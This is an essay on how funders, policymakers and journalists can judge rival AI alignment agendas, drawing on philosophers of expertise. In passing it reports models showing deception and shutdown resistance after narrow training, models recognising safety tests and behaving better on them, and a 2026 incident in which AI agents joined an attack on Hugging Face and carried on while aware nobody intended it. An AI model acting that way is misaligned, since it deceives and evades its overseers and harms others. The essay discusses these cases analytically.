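# How Non-Experts Can Choose Between Competing AI Alignment Research Agendas

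## The choice and the rival research agendas

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, behave as people intend. They disagree about which lines of research are worth pursuing, and the people who fund, regulate or report on the work usually cannot check the technical claims. A donor with one million pounds, for example, might have to choose between two proposals. One team wants to improve how companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, so that the models follow instructions and written rules more reliably. The other wants to design AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Each team thinks the other's work will not help, and the donor cannot follow either argument well enough to tell who is right.

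The donor is made up, but real people hold both opinions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes building machines that provably meet human requirements as the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, explained why in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He said that guardrails try to prevent harm, but that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary. Anyone who accepts this will think better training is insufficient for the same reason.

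*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the alignment researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, makes the opposite case. It argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols and not for the physical world. In its main example, the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover the landing. On one analysis, software faults account for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other four fifths. One reader replied that the essay argues against a stronger claim than some proponents make, since they ask for narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To settle this disagreement, the donor would have to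 know how much of a DNA synthesiser's behaviour a proof can cover.

Someone in this position is a novice, even if they are skilled in other fields, because they must choose between experts whose technical claims they cannot check. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/2-expert problem.

### Alignment and research agendas

Researchers do not agree on what alignment is. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives a common definition: an AI system is aligned when its goals, values and behaviour all match what its makers or operators intended. But scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice current research deals only with behaviour and uses "alignment" to mean getting AI to behave as intended.

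Even the working sense covers quite different projects. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals called "alignment". Under "task reliability", an aligned system does the job its developer or user sets it. Under "social judiciousness", it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, such as discrimination or addiction, even when it works exactly as designed. Under "takeover avoidance", a highly capable future system does not pursue goals that people would reject and could no longer stop. Researchers worried about takeover first used the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and the wider uses came later.

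A research agenda is a line of research with a stated view of what could go wrong with AI and how the work would help prevent it. Someone choosing between agendas needs to consider both parts, because a team can do excellent work on a danger that never arrives, or identify the right danger but have no way to reduce it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the broadest recent map of the field, records a "theory of change" for most agendas, which explains how the work would lead to a safer outcome. For many it also records a "target case" (average, pessimistic or worst-case), which is how bad a situation the researchers are preparing for. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry, so the review is useful as an overview of the field but is a poor basis for judging the agendas.

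### The main agendas

The agenda with the most people tries to align models through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. A related method uses written principles to generate the feedback (Großmann 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). Nearly every large AI company pursues this work. It rests on hopeful assumptions, set out by Arb Research, that AI improves smoothly, that models find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice, and that alignment is easier than the abilities that would make a model dangerous. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a cautious version of this outlook, arguing that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

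Human feedback fails when people do not understand the work they are grading, so researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help them judge it. One way is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate relies on the claim that true statements are ultimately easier to defend convincingly than false ones. Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute both work on it, and they prepare for the worst case, where a system more capable than its supervisors may try to fool them.

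Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings. In the ambitious form, they break a model into components, describe what each one computes, and use the result to predict how the model will act in untested situations. They assume that outward good behaviour may mislead. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a more modest form, in which researchers give up on a complete account and use lighter tools to detect particular faults, such as a hidden goal. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities have teams in this area.

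Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) includes tests of whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, whether it has knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons, and whether it understands its own situation. Model organisms are small models that researchers deliberately build to show a fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. In related experiments, researchers train a model on one narrow antisocial task. Arb Research report that deception and resistance to shutdown can follow, although nobody trained for them. The non-profits METR and Apollo Research work on evaluations alongside the companies and the UK institute. The case for this work depends on dangerous traits appearing in tests before they cause harm in the real world.

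Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, try to define agents, goals and concepts precisely enough to prove theorems about them. One question they study is how a system that rewrites itself could keep its original goals. They focus on strong superintelligence, and they think safe design will require a general understanding of such systems that does not depend on how engineers build today's models. They are scattered individuals and very small groups, including Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy.

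AI systems meant to come with proofs of safety need a formal statement of acceptable behaviour, a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a check that the AI's output satisfies the statement within the model. The approach is designed for the worst case. Tegmark and Omohundro are prominent advocates, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme in this area, *Safeguarded AI*, backed by £59m of public money. The agenda has lately moved towards software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes having neural networks write formally verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. The ARIA programme began with the hope that powerful AI would reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". In the programme's May 2026 restatement, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on that less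 likely and concentrates on tools for verifying software, hardware and critical infrastructure.

Another agenda is AI control, in which researchers assume that a system may be working against its overseers and look for ways to get useful work from it while preventing sabotage.

The agendas differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimated that in 2025 more than 500 full-time workers worked on training methods, 100 to 200 on models' internal workings, 10 to 100 on guaranteed safety, and three on Kosoy's theoretical programme. These figures don't reliably show which agendas researchers find most promising. A company that sells a language model has to train it to follow instructions whatever its staff believe about superintelligence, so much of the work on training would exist even if nobody had a view about the worst case. An agenda may be small because it is unpromising, or because nobody can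 sell what it produces.

### Disagreements about facts, dangers and values

Two experts who reject each other's agendas may disagree about the facts, about which danger deserves the effort, or about how AI systems should behave. These disagreements look much the same to the donor, because in each case both experts say the other's work is no use.

Disagreements about facts are ones that evidence or proof could in principle settle, such as whether a model that behaved well in training will continue to do so in new circumstances, whether debate favours the truth, and how much a proof can establish about the physical world. Even an established theorem may not settle such a question in practice. Großmann cites a result that, for sufficiently general kinds of AI system, it is undecidable whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input, which means that no procedure can answer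 correctly in all cases. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out proofs of safety, since Großmann grants that particular, restricted systems may still be easy to verify. The same work shows that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs, which counts against relying on tests. A donor who heard only some of these findings would be too confident about what proofs or tests can do.

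Disagreements about dangers often depend on whether an expert fears that AI will be too incompetent or too competent. Jha and colleagues give the example of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Someone worried about misinformation will want to fund work that reduces them. Someone worried about a takeover may object to the same work, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the systems more capable and may help a misaligned one scheme against its overseers. The two can agree on every measurement of how often a model hallucinates and still disagree about the work. Even so, part of their disagreement is factual. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other ideals first must find one implausible. That inference seems slightly too quick, since a person could think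 a takeover possible and still give priority to people whom existing systems harm now. But it does show that a dispute about priorities usually involves a forecast.

Disagreements about values concern whose intentions an AI system should follow and what counts as good behaviour. They arise even in work that looks purely technical. Großmann gives the example of an early method for removing bias from the numerical representations of words, which removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. Proofs also depend on value judgements, because a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and specifications contain choices about acceptable risk. ARIA funds six teams to work on questions of this kind. One proposal in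 the literature is to choose principles through a fair process, without assuming a single correct set of values. Großmann accepts this as an improvement but observes that people must then agree on what makes a process fair.

A donor can often tell whether a dispute is about facts or values by asking each team what it would recommend if the other side's forecasts turned out to be right. If the recommendation changes, the dispute is mainly factual, and the donor needs a way to judge which experts to believe. If it stays the same, the teams differ in their priorities or values. Technical knowledge still helps in working out consequences, but it gives nobody special authority over how much a present injustice should weigh against a future catastrophe, so the donor may decide that without deferring to anyone.

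Some experts reject the choice as posed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, calls for stopping AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann thinks that nobody can solve it once and for all, and that well-aligned systems could still collectively do serious harm through their interactions with one another and with institutions. A donor who accepted either view would withhold money from both proposals, or at least pay for political and institutional work as well.

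### What a funder, a policymaker and a journalist each decide

A donor with a million pounds can give it all to one team, split it, or keep some for next year, and so does not have to decide which team is right. The donor needs to compare how much good the next hundred thousand pounds would do in each place, which depends on the merits of the ideas and on who else is funding them.

A policymaker can commission research, as the British government does through ARIA, and can also require it. Requirements apply even to people who never accepted the view of danger behind them, and vague wording in those requirements does damage. Jha and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which refers to alignment with human intent and to evaluating models with appropriate tools, but does not distinguish between different ideals of alignment in its treatment of audits. Auditing a model for demographic bias requires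 different methods and staff from auditing it for the ability to copy itself to other computers. An official could order one audit, believe that "alignment" had been dealt with, and leave the other danger unexamined.

Advice written for policymakers does not always help them choose between agendas. Singapore AISI listed specification, proof-based design, interpretability and monitoring as parts of one programme of worthwhile research. Such a list helps a government that has neglected the whole field, but it is less useful to an official with one contract to award, because researchers can agree that every item belongs on the list and still disagree about which to fund.

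A journalist decides how much space and weight to give each view, starting with whom to include. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents the wider argument about AI as a debate among a range of competing voices rather than two sides. The picture above it shows the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Timnit Gebru alongside the head of Anthropic, a White House adviser and Steve Bannon. That selection is reasonable for a story about politics, but in a story about whether interpretability works, it would give readers a poor idea of who understands the subject.

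The consequences of a mistake also differ. A reporter who gives three paragraphs to a weak agenda can correct the impression in the next article, but a legislator who makes the agenda compulsory may bind companies to it for years. Evidence that justifies mentioning an agenda, or giving it a small exploratory grant, may therefore not be enough to justify requiring it by law.

### Why alignment is a hard case for outsiders

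People without medical training can choose between surgeons by asking how earlier patients fared. The alignment field offers little comparable evidence. It has had its name for about ten years, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the speed of technical change. Plans also go out of date quickly. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a programme that changed course less than two years after its founding document was published in early 2024, because AI had advanced faster than its director expected.

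Much of what experts think is also unpublished. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews, which its author conducted because many of the field's ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared offices. A novice who reads every published paper may still not know which views insiders consider settled and which they consider eccentric.

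Several agendas are most concerned with an outcome that lies in the future. As Jha and colleagues noted in mid-2026, researchers who want to prevent a takeover do not yet have generally superhuman systems to work on, so they study substitutes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how researchers measure something, such as honesty on a test or the behaviour of a model organism, and then judge how far the result bears on a much more advanced AI. A novice may be able to check that the measurement took place, but experts disagree about the judgement. More studies do not necessarily help, because studies that share assumptions and methods can all be wrong in the same direction. Singapore AISI says that assessing loss-of-control risk is still much more a matter of prediction than of empirical science, although researchers can now measure some of the abilities that loss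 of control would involve.

Another difficulty with testing current systems is that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, probably because they had learned to recognise tests.

Alignment failures already happen, so outsiders have some evidence to go on. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, which Großmann quotes, found that agents had recognised that nobody intended the attack and had carried on, one of them noting that its peers were doing the same. The incident is strong evidence that training had not produced dependable behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what to fund. An advocate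 of proofs can cite it to show that training fails, an advocate of better training can treat it as a defect to correct in the next round, and an interpretability researcher can ask what was going on inside the models. If researchers state in advance what behaviour they are aiming for and what result would count as failure, donors at least have something to hold them to later. Otherwise, as Großmann warns, people can call almost any bad outcome "misaligned" afterwards.

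Finally, many of the experts work for the companies whose products are under study. Arb Research list large safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though they estimate that safety staff make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of the five big companies they examined. A donor could listen only to independent researchers, but outside auditors need access to a company's models and records to examine them properly, and Singapore AISI report that the secure access that exists falls short of what is technically possible.

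A reviewer can be independent of the AI companies and still have ties to the competing agendas. Arb's review received funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the agendas the review covers. The reviewers sort the field by a set of core problems, which appears in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025). The set comes from a list that David Dalrymple published in 2023 together with his hopes for solving the problems. Dalrymple was directing ARIA's programme on proofs of safety when it changed course in 2025. The list may well be good, but a donor who compares agendas by how many core problems they address is using a measure designed by an advocate of one of those agendas.

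## What philosophers say a novice can use to judge experts

### Blind trust

The donor's problem is much older than AI. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) raised a modern version of the question in *Epistemic Dependence*, which begins with his observation that he believed a great many things for which he had no evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) explains that Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs himself, but the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, for him to check them all.

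Hardwig concluded that laypeople who rely on an expert trust that expert blindly. He did not deny that they learn things this way. A patient who believes a competent doctor can learn what the illness is, but has no good reason to believe this doctor rather than another, so choosing a competent one was in effect luck. If that is right, a donor who funds the better of two alignment teams is also lucky, no matter how long the donor spent comparing them.

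Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agreed that novices usually lack the expert's reasons, but argued that they can have their own reasons for thinking one expert's case is better than another's. If a stranger in the street states a difficult mathematical proposition, it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child, and the listener can find that out without doing any mathematics. Similarly, if you were sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the make and colour of each passing car, you would reasonably believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

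Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman pointed out that when two experts contradict each other, this rule supports both equally. To choose between them, the novice has to learn something about the experts themselves.

It also matters what sort of expertise the novice is looking for. In the strong sense, according to Goldman, experts have a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in their field and the skill to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. If two people flatly disagree about the main questions, at most one of them is an expert in the strong sense, even if both have read everything. Grundmann's chapter *Experts* gives the example of Franz Gall, a phrenologist who judged people's characters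 from the shape of their skulls. Gall was never an expert on personality, because nobody can judge it competently that way. Similarly, someone who leads an alignment agenda knows a lot about that agenda but may not know how to make AI safe.

### Arguments and how experts handle them

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have for trusting one expert more than another: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who rate the expertise of others), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thought the list might be incomplete.

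Arguments are the most obvious place to start, but most of what experts say to each other is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. Statements a novice can check are called exoteric. Some statements are esoteric because of their technical vocabulary, but others are easy to understand. For example, anyone can understand the claim that a language model has a hidden goal, but testing it takes specialised tools and access to the model. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about.

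An argument rarely gives a novice what Goldman called direct justification, in which the listener has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. He thought indirect justification was more realistic. The novice watches how the experts argue, infers which of them knows more, and concludes that this expert is more likely to be right. Suppose Ann has a reply to every piece of evidence Ben offers, and Ben never manages to reply to hers. The novice cannot tell whether Ann's replies are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that she has more information or a better method. Goldman called this dialectical superiority and distinguished it from skill in debate. He gave much less weight to speed and fluency, since a well-coached witness can have both.

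Critics doubt that novices can tell these things apart. Grundmann gives dialectical skill no substantial weight, and describes a German television debate from January 2019 about nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. The German Society for Pneumology had reviewed 400 papers and concluded that the gases harm old and ill people even at levels below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, replied in a paper that 113 others signed, most of them doctors. He argued that if this were true, regular smokers, who inhale vastly higher concentrations, would die within months. On television Köhler was quick and his argument fit common sense, while his opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. Both were professors, and the audience did not know what to think. But viewers could have learned from Wikipedia that Köhler had never done research on nitrogen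 oxides, that the epidemiologist had, and that the overwhelming majority of the relevant scientists agreed with the epidemiologist.

The example is good evidence against relying on live performance but weaker evidence against Goldman's proposal, because a slow written exchange would have given the epidemiologist time to answer the point about smokers. Alignment researchers conduct many of their arguments in writing, on sites where critics' comments stay attached to the essay, but it can still be hard to tell who is ahead. In the exchange about formal verification, a novice can see that the reader who defended narrower guarantees, such as one for a DNA synthesiser, answered the essay's objection. But that reader also conceded part of the position the essay was attacking, and whether the rest is worth a million pounds is an esoteric question.

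### Agreement, credentials and interests

A novice can count the experts on each side, which seems easier than following their arguments, but not every additional expert adds evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by asking the followers, even if the guru is usually right. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong, a condition called conditional independence. The second expert can meet this condition even after learning the idea from the first, for example by looking for faults the first had missed and finding none.

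Goldman thought that a novice might be able to choose between two experts by counting how many others agree with each, if nearly all the other experts are on one side. A modest majority is much less useful, because the smaller group may be more reliable or may think more independently. In alignment, an outsider has little chance of finding out whether either is true. Many of the field's ideas circulate only in conversation, so two researchers who agree may have reached their view separately or by talking to each other.

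Credentials are also a form of agreement. According to Goldman, established authorities certify students who have mastered the methods and facts that the authorities consider fundamental. This works well if the authorities are right about what is fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other machine-learning researchers think someone is competent in their methods. But agent foundations researchers believe that a safe design needs a general theory that does not depend on those methods. The doctorate does not show whether they are right, and a donor who treated it as if it did would favour one side of the dispute from the start.

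Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman thinks a novice with no other evidence should trust an expert who has no motive to mislead over one who clearly does. Motives can distort sincere opinions as well as produce lies, and he cited evidence that company-funded drug studies reached unfavourable conclusions much less often than studies with non-profit funding. Bias across a whole field worried him more, because the field's members will confirm one another's opinions and outsiders will find it hard to detect. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money might, for instance, habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is. Every alignment agenda also competes for money, and its researchers depend on company salaries or their next grant, so a donor will rarely find a team with no interest at stake.

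### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without being experts themselves, he argued, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can judge it) at another. For example, when Goldman was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly gets predictions like this right, a novice can conclude that the person has some special knowledge, even without learning their method.

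A successful repair or treatment can provide the same sort of evidence. A patient may have no idea which medicine to take but can notice getting better. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation of such successes, because many of these questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many procedures to choose from. The novice also doesn't have to check every expert. Once a few have proved themselves, it is reasonable to think that the people they trained have learned similar methods, and the proven experts can vouch for others.

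Grundmann accepts that novices can judge experts by their track records, but thinks this rarely works. There are few predictions to check in mathematics, history and philosophy, and many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople cannot interpret the results. He also points out that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy. A long line of teachers and students is therefore no evidence of expertise unless somebody in the line had a real record of success.

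Alignment is a hard case because the most important predictions are about AI systems far more capable than people. An outsider could check them only once such systems existed, which would be too late to decide what research to fund. Repairs are also harder to observe than in Goldman's examples. A driver can tell whether a repaired car starts, but if a model stops giving harmful answers in tests, the researchers may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned to recognise tests, as probably happened in the experiment that Großmann describes. Outsiders can eventually check smaller predictions, such as whether a team would build the tool it promised, or whether models could do a certain task by a certain year. The results are useful evidence about the team, but a team could be right about all of these and still be wrong about superintelligence.

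### Anderson's ladder of expertise

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that any voter with a high-school education and web access can responsibly judge policies that depend on complicated science by judging whom to believe. In her account, the voter has to assess whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and is epistemically responsible, meaning that the speaker responds properly to evidence and criticism. The voter should then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree.

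For expertise she offered a ladder with eight rungs:

1. laypeople
2. people with a science degree, or a professional qualification in a distant applied science
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals
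7. scientists whose findings other experts recognise and build on, as shown by citations and major grants
8. leaders of the field, who have opened up major lines of research or developed standard methods, and who may have won major prizes

Anderson thinks a speaker's testimony deserves more weight the higher the speaker ranks in expertise, with the weight rising especially steeply over the top three levels. She applied her criteria to climate change. At the time, a web search for "global warming" led first to Wikipedia, and from there to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and to a survey of published papers. Three-quarters of the papers explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing global warming, and none rejected the claim.

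The ladder works for climate science because people broadly agree on what the field is, but there is no such agreement about alignment. A doctorate in machine learning puts someone on the fifth rung if alignment is a branch of machine learning, but only on the third or fourth if it is a branch of mathematics. Tegmark, a physicist, would count as an outsider under most definitions of the field.

The upper rungs are harder to apply to alignment research. Much of it appears on forums and company websites, or is never published, so regular publication in journals is a poor test of who is active. Citations favour big agendas whatever their merits, because the handful of people on Kosoy's theoretical programme cannot cite one another nearly as often as the hundreds who work on training methods. Grants are the worst of these signs for a donor to rely on, because a donor who funds a team for having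 won major grants is following earlier donors who may have known no more about the subject.

### Dishonesty, irresponsibility and the whale fossils

Most of Anderson's signs of dishonesty are things an outsider could look up. They include money from people with a stake in the claim, earlier plagiarism or faked data, and repeated citation of research that does not support the speaker's claims. She also lists cherry-picking data, quoting out of context, persistently misrepresenting opponents, and falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

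Misrepresentation is probably the most useful of these to someone comparing agendas. A donor can ask each team to summarise the other's plan, then ask the other team whether the summary is fair. This requires no technical knowledge, but one bad summary might only show carelessness, and Anderson was concerned with people who keep misrepresenting their opponents.

Anderson considers it a sign of irresponsibility when people refuse to answer to other researchers. They may avoid peer review, withhold their data or methods without good reason, or go to the press before making their case to experts. They may also promote crackpot theories in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, or choose to associate with crackpots. Anderson would count only theories that the public generally knows to be baseless, since a layperson might not recognise other crackpot theories.

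The remaining sign, which Anderson called "dialogic irrationality", is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of forms between one species and another. A palaeontologist answers with the whale. A series of fossils runs from a four-legged hoofed animal through several intermediate forms to modern toothed whales, and the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denier had said that two of the animals could not be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles, the reply would have been false but would have had the form of a rational response.

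Anderson's rule about peer review is meant to make researchers answer to informed critics. It seems better to judge alignment researchers by that purpose, because applying the rule literally would make a large part of the field look irresponsible. A forum essay whose author replies to detailed objections may serve the purpose better than a journal article that nobody discusses. Secrecy is harder to judge. A company that withholds the details of a safety method may say that publishing them would help attackers or competitors. To decide whether this is a good reason, the donor needs technical facts about the method.

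Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality applies to alignment research with little change, because so much of the argument is public. But the test is very easy to pass, as the false reply about reptiles shows. It excludes people who have stopped listening, and two serious research teams will usually both pass. Silence is also weak evidence of irrationality, because Anderson applies the test only where the two sides have demonstrably engaged with each other, and a researcher who has not answered an objection on a forum may never have seen it.

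### Acting before there is a consensus

Anderson says laypeople should suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus. She does not see disagreement at the frontier of a science as a defect, because researchers with different methods and hunches look for different evidence and correct one another's biases. This makes it significant when nearly all of them eventually agree.

Anderson's advice is reasonable for deciding what to believe, but a funder also has to decide what to do with the money. Keeping it for another year may be a bad choice if the research is urgent, and might even prolong the disagreement, since somebody has to pay for the work that would settle it. A donor who follows Anderson and has no opinion about which agenda is right still needs some basis for deciding how much to give to each.

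*Judging Expert Trustworthiness* distinguishes epistemic trust (trust in what experts say is true) from recommendation trust (trust in what they say people should do), and argues that a novice faces extra difficulties with recommendations. An obvious one is that recommendations also depend on goals. An interpretability researcher might be completely reliable about what a tool can detect and still recommend funding it because they care more about scientific understanding than about preventing a catastrophe in the next five years.

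Grundmann gives laypeople a simpler procedure. They should first trust members of the scientific community, because science normally selects trained people, exposes them to open competition and rewards critical thinking, and then follow the consensus among those members. They should withdraw that trust if they learn that a science has stopped working properly, as in Nazi Germany or under Lysenko in the Soviet Union. This procedure would have given viewers of the nitrogen oxide debate the right answer. It helps a donor less, because both teams may belong to the scientific community and there is no consensus to follow. It would also count against people who work outside scientific institutions, and in a field as young as alignment that could exclude some people with good ideas.

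### Levy's objection

Goldman accepted that novices will often lack the information they need, and as *The emergent basis of expert trust* notes, this brings back the problem of blind trust. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that the usual criteria are signs of reliable expertise and that people use them. But he argues that when a dispute persists, using them well takes a good deal of expertise, so they fail the people who most need them.

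A novice might judge an expert by whether other experts agree. But those who dissent from a scientific consensus often accept that most experts disagree with them and attribute the majority opinion to groupthink. To assess this, a novice would need to know how much the scientists in that field ought to rely on one another. They all do so a great deal. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. According to Levy, the proper amount of deference differs from field to field, and only people with real knowledge of a field can tell whether its members defer too much.

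The other criteria have similar problems. Companies that wanted to cast doubt on inconvenient science found allies with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Climate scientists need grants and want prestige, so their critics can accuse them of having interests too. Track records are often open to dispute. A driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Even deaths, which are easy to count, may not settle an argument. Levy cites an estimate that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

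Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the scientists who work there and the journals those scientists respect. Climate sceptics do much the same, but start from unreliable sources. They may have checked credentials and funding just as carefully, and checking more carefully would not help them. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle an expert dispute to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions in someone else's field. Such experts are usually unreliable, and the novice knows even less than they do.

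This could easily happen with alignment agendas. A donor who admires the big AI companies will find plenty of support for work on training, because the researchers have impressive jobs, hundreds of colleagues agree with them, and the products mostly work. Another donor, who learned about the subject from people worried about an AI takeover, will regard the jobs as a conflict of interest, the agreement as groupthink, and the products as irrelevant to superintelligence. Both have gone through Goldman's list conscientiously, but they can't use it to work out which of them started from the right views.

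Levy seems too pessimistic about track records, however. He grants that some records are easy to understand, but says that disputes where such records exist do not last, because "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That may be true of old controversies such as climate change, but alignment researchers have made predictions about the next few years, and nobody can use the results yet. When the results come in, the experts may well argue about whether they are relevant, as Levy would expect. A donor can reduce this problem by asking both teams beforehand which results would count.

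### Experts who want something from the novice

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Alexander Guerrero describes "strategic expertise contexts", where the expert may have a reason to mislead. The expert knows much more than the novice, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the novice some reason for doubt. One of his examples is a scientist who wants a grant from the listener. The scientist need not be lying, but the purpose of the conversation is to get the money, and telling the truth may or may not be the best way to do that.

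Guerrero separates four questions a novice can ask about a person: whether they are an expert at all, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they sincerely believe that what they are saying is the truest thing they could say, and whether this particular claim is likely to be correct. Evidence that helps answer one question may not help answer another. For example, a doctorate is some evidence that an applicant is an expert, but not that the applicant has mentioned the experiments that failed.

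Guerrero is doubtful about most of the standard signs in these conditions. A coach can train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even with nothing of substance to say, and novices will not notice because they cannot follow the substance. Declarations of interest help less than people hope, since nearly all experts want to make a name for themselves or see their views spread. He thinks better of track records, but the novice needs two kinds. One shows that the expert has been right in ways an outsider can observe. The other shows integrity, such as disclosing unwelcome results and not claiming knowledge outside their own subject. Either record may be missing or hard to find. Alignment is a young field with no accepted view of what success is, and Guerrero says either problem can make a record of success impossible.

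Guerrero's remedies are mainly institutional. Sometimes people can arrange matters so that experts lose out if they are wrong. Chinese airline officials responsible for preparing their computers for the year 2000 had to be in the air on one of the airline's planes at midnight when that year began. A donor could pay a grant in instalments, each conditional on a result that an outsider can observe. Guerrero warns that a badly chosen target makes things worse, as when companies tie executives' pay to the share price and the executives commit fraud to raise it. This danger is serious in alignment, because a team paid for better scores on a safety test has a reason to train its model for the test.

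Guerrero also proposes a public database that would record experts' credentials, past successes and failures, and evidence about their integrity. Courts, officials and journalists could draw experts from it at random, so that nobody could pick only the convenient ones. But somebody would have to decide who belongs in the database. If it included everyone who works on alignment, a random draw would mostly select people who work on training methods, because most alignment jobs are in that area.

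### How far the objections reach

Other philosophers think that novices can learn to use the criteria better. Johnny Brennan, whose proposal Levy discusses, is cautiously optimistic. Brennan worries that people who already hold a wrong opinion need the criteria most and are least likely to apply them properly, and suggests that they examine their own reasoning as critically as they examine the experts. To do this, a donor might write down what would count against each team before reading its proposal, and then check whether they judged the team they liked more leniently.

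Being honest with yourself about your biases should help with favouritism, but it does not supply missing knowledge, such as where the boundary of a field lies. One of Brennan's examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan regards Happer as a trespasser and asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy replies that the case is even harder, because climate science uses a lot of physics and some physicists really are experts in climate science.

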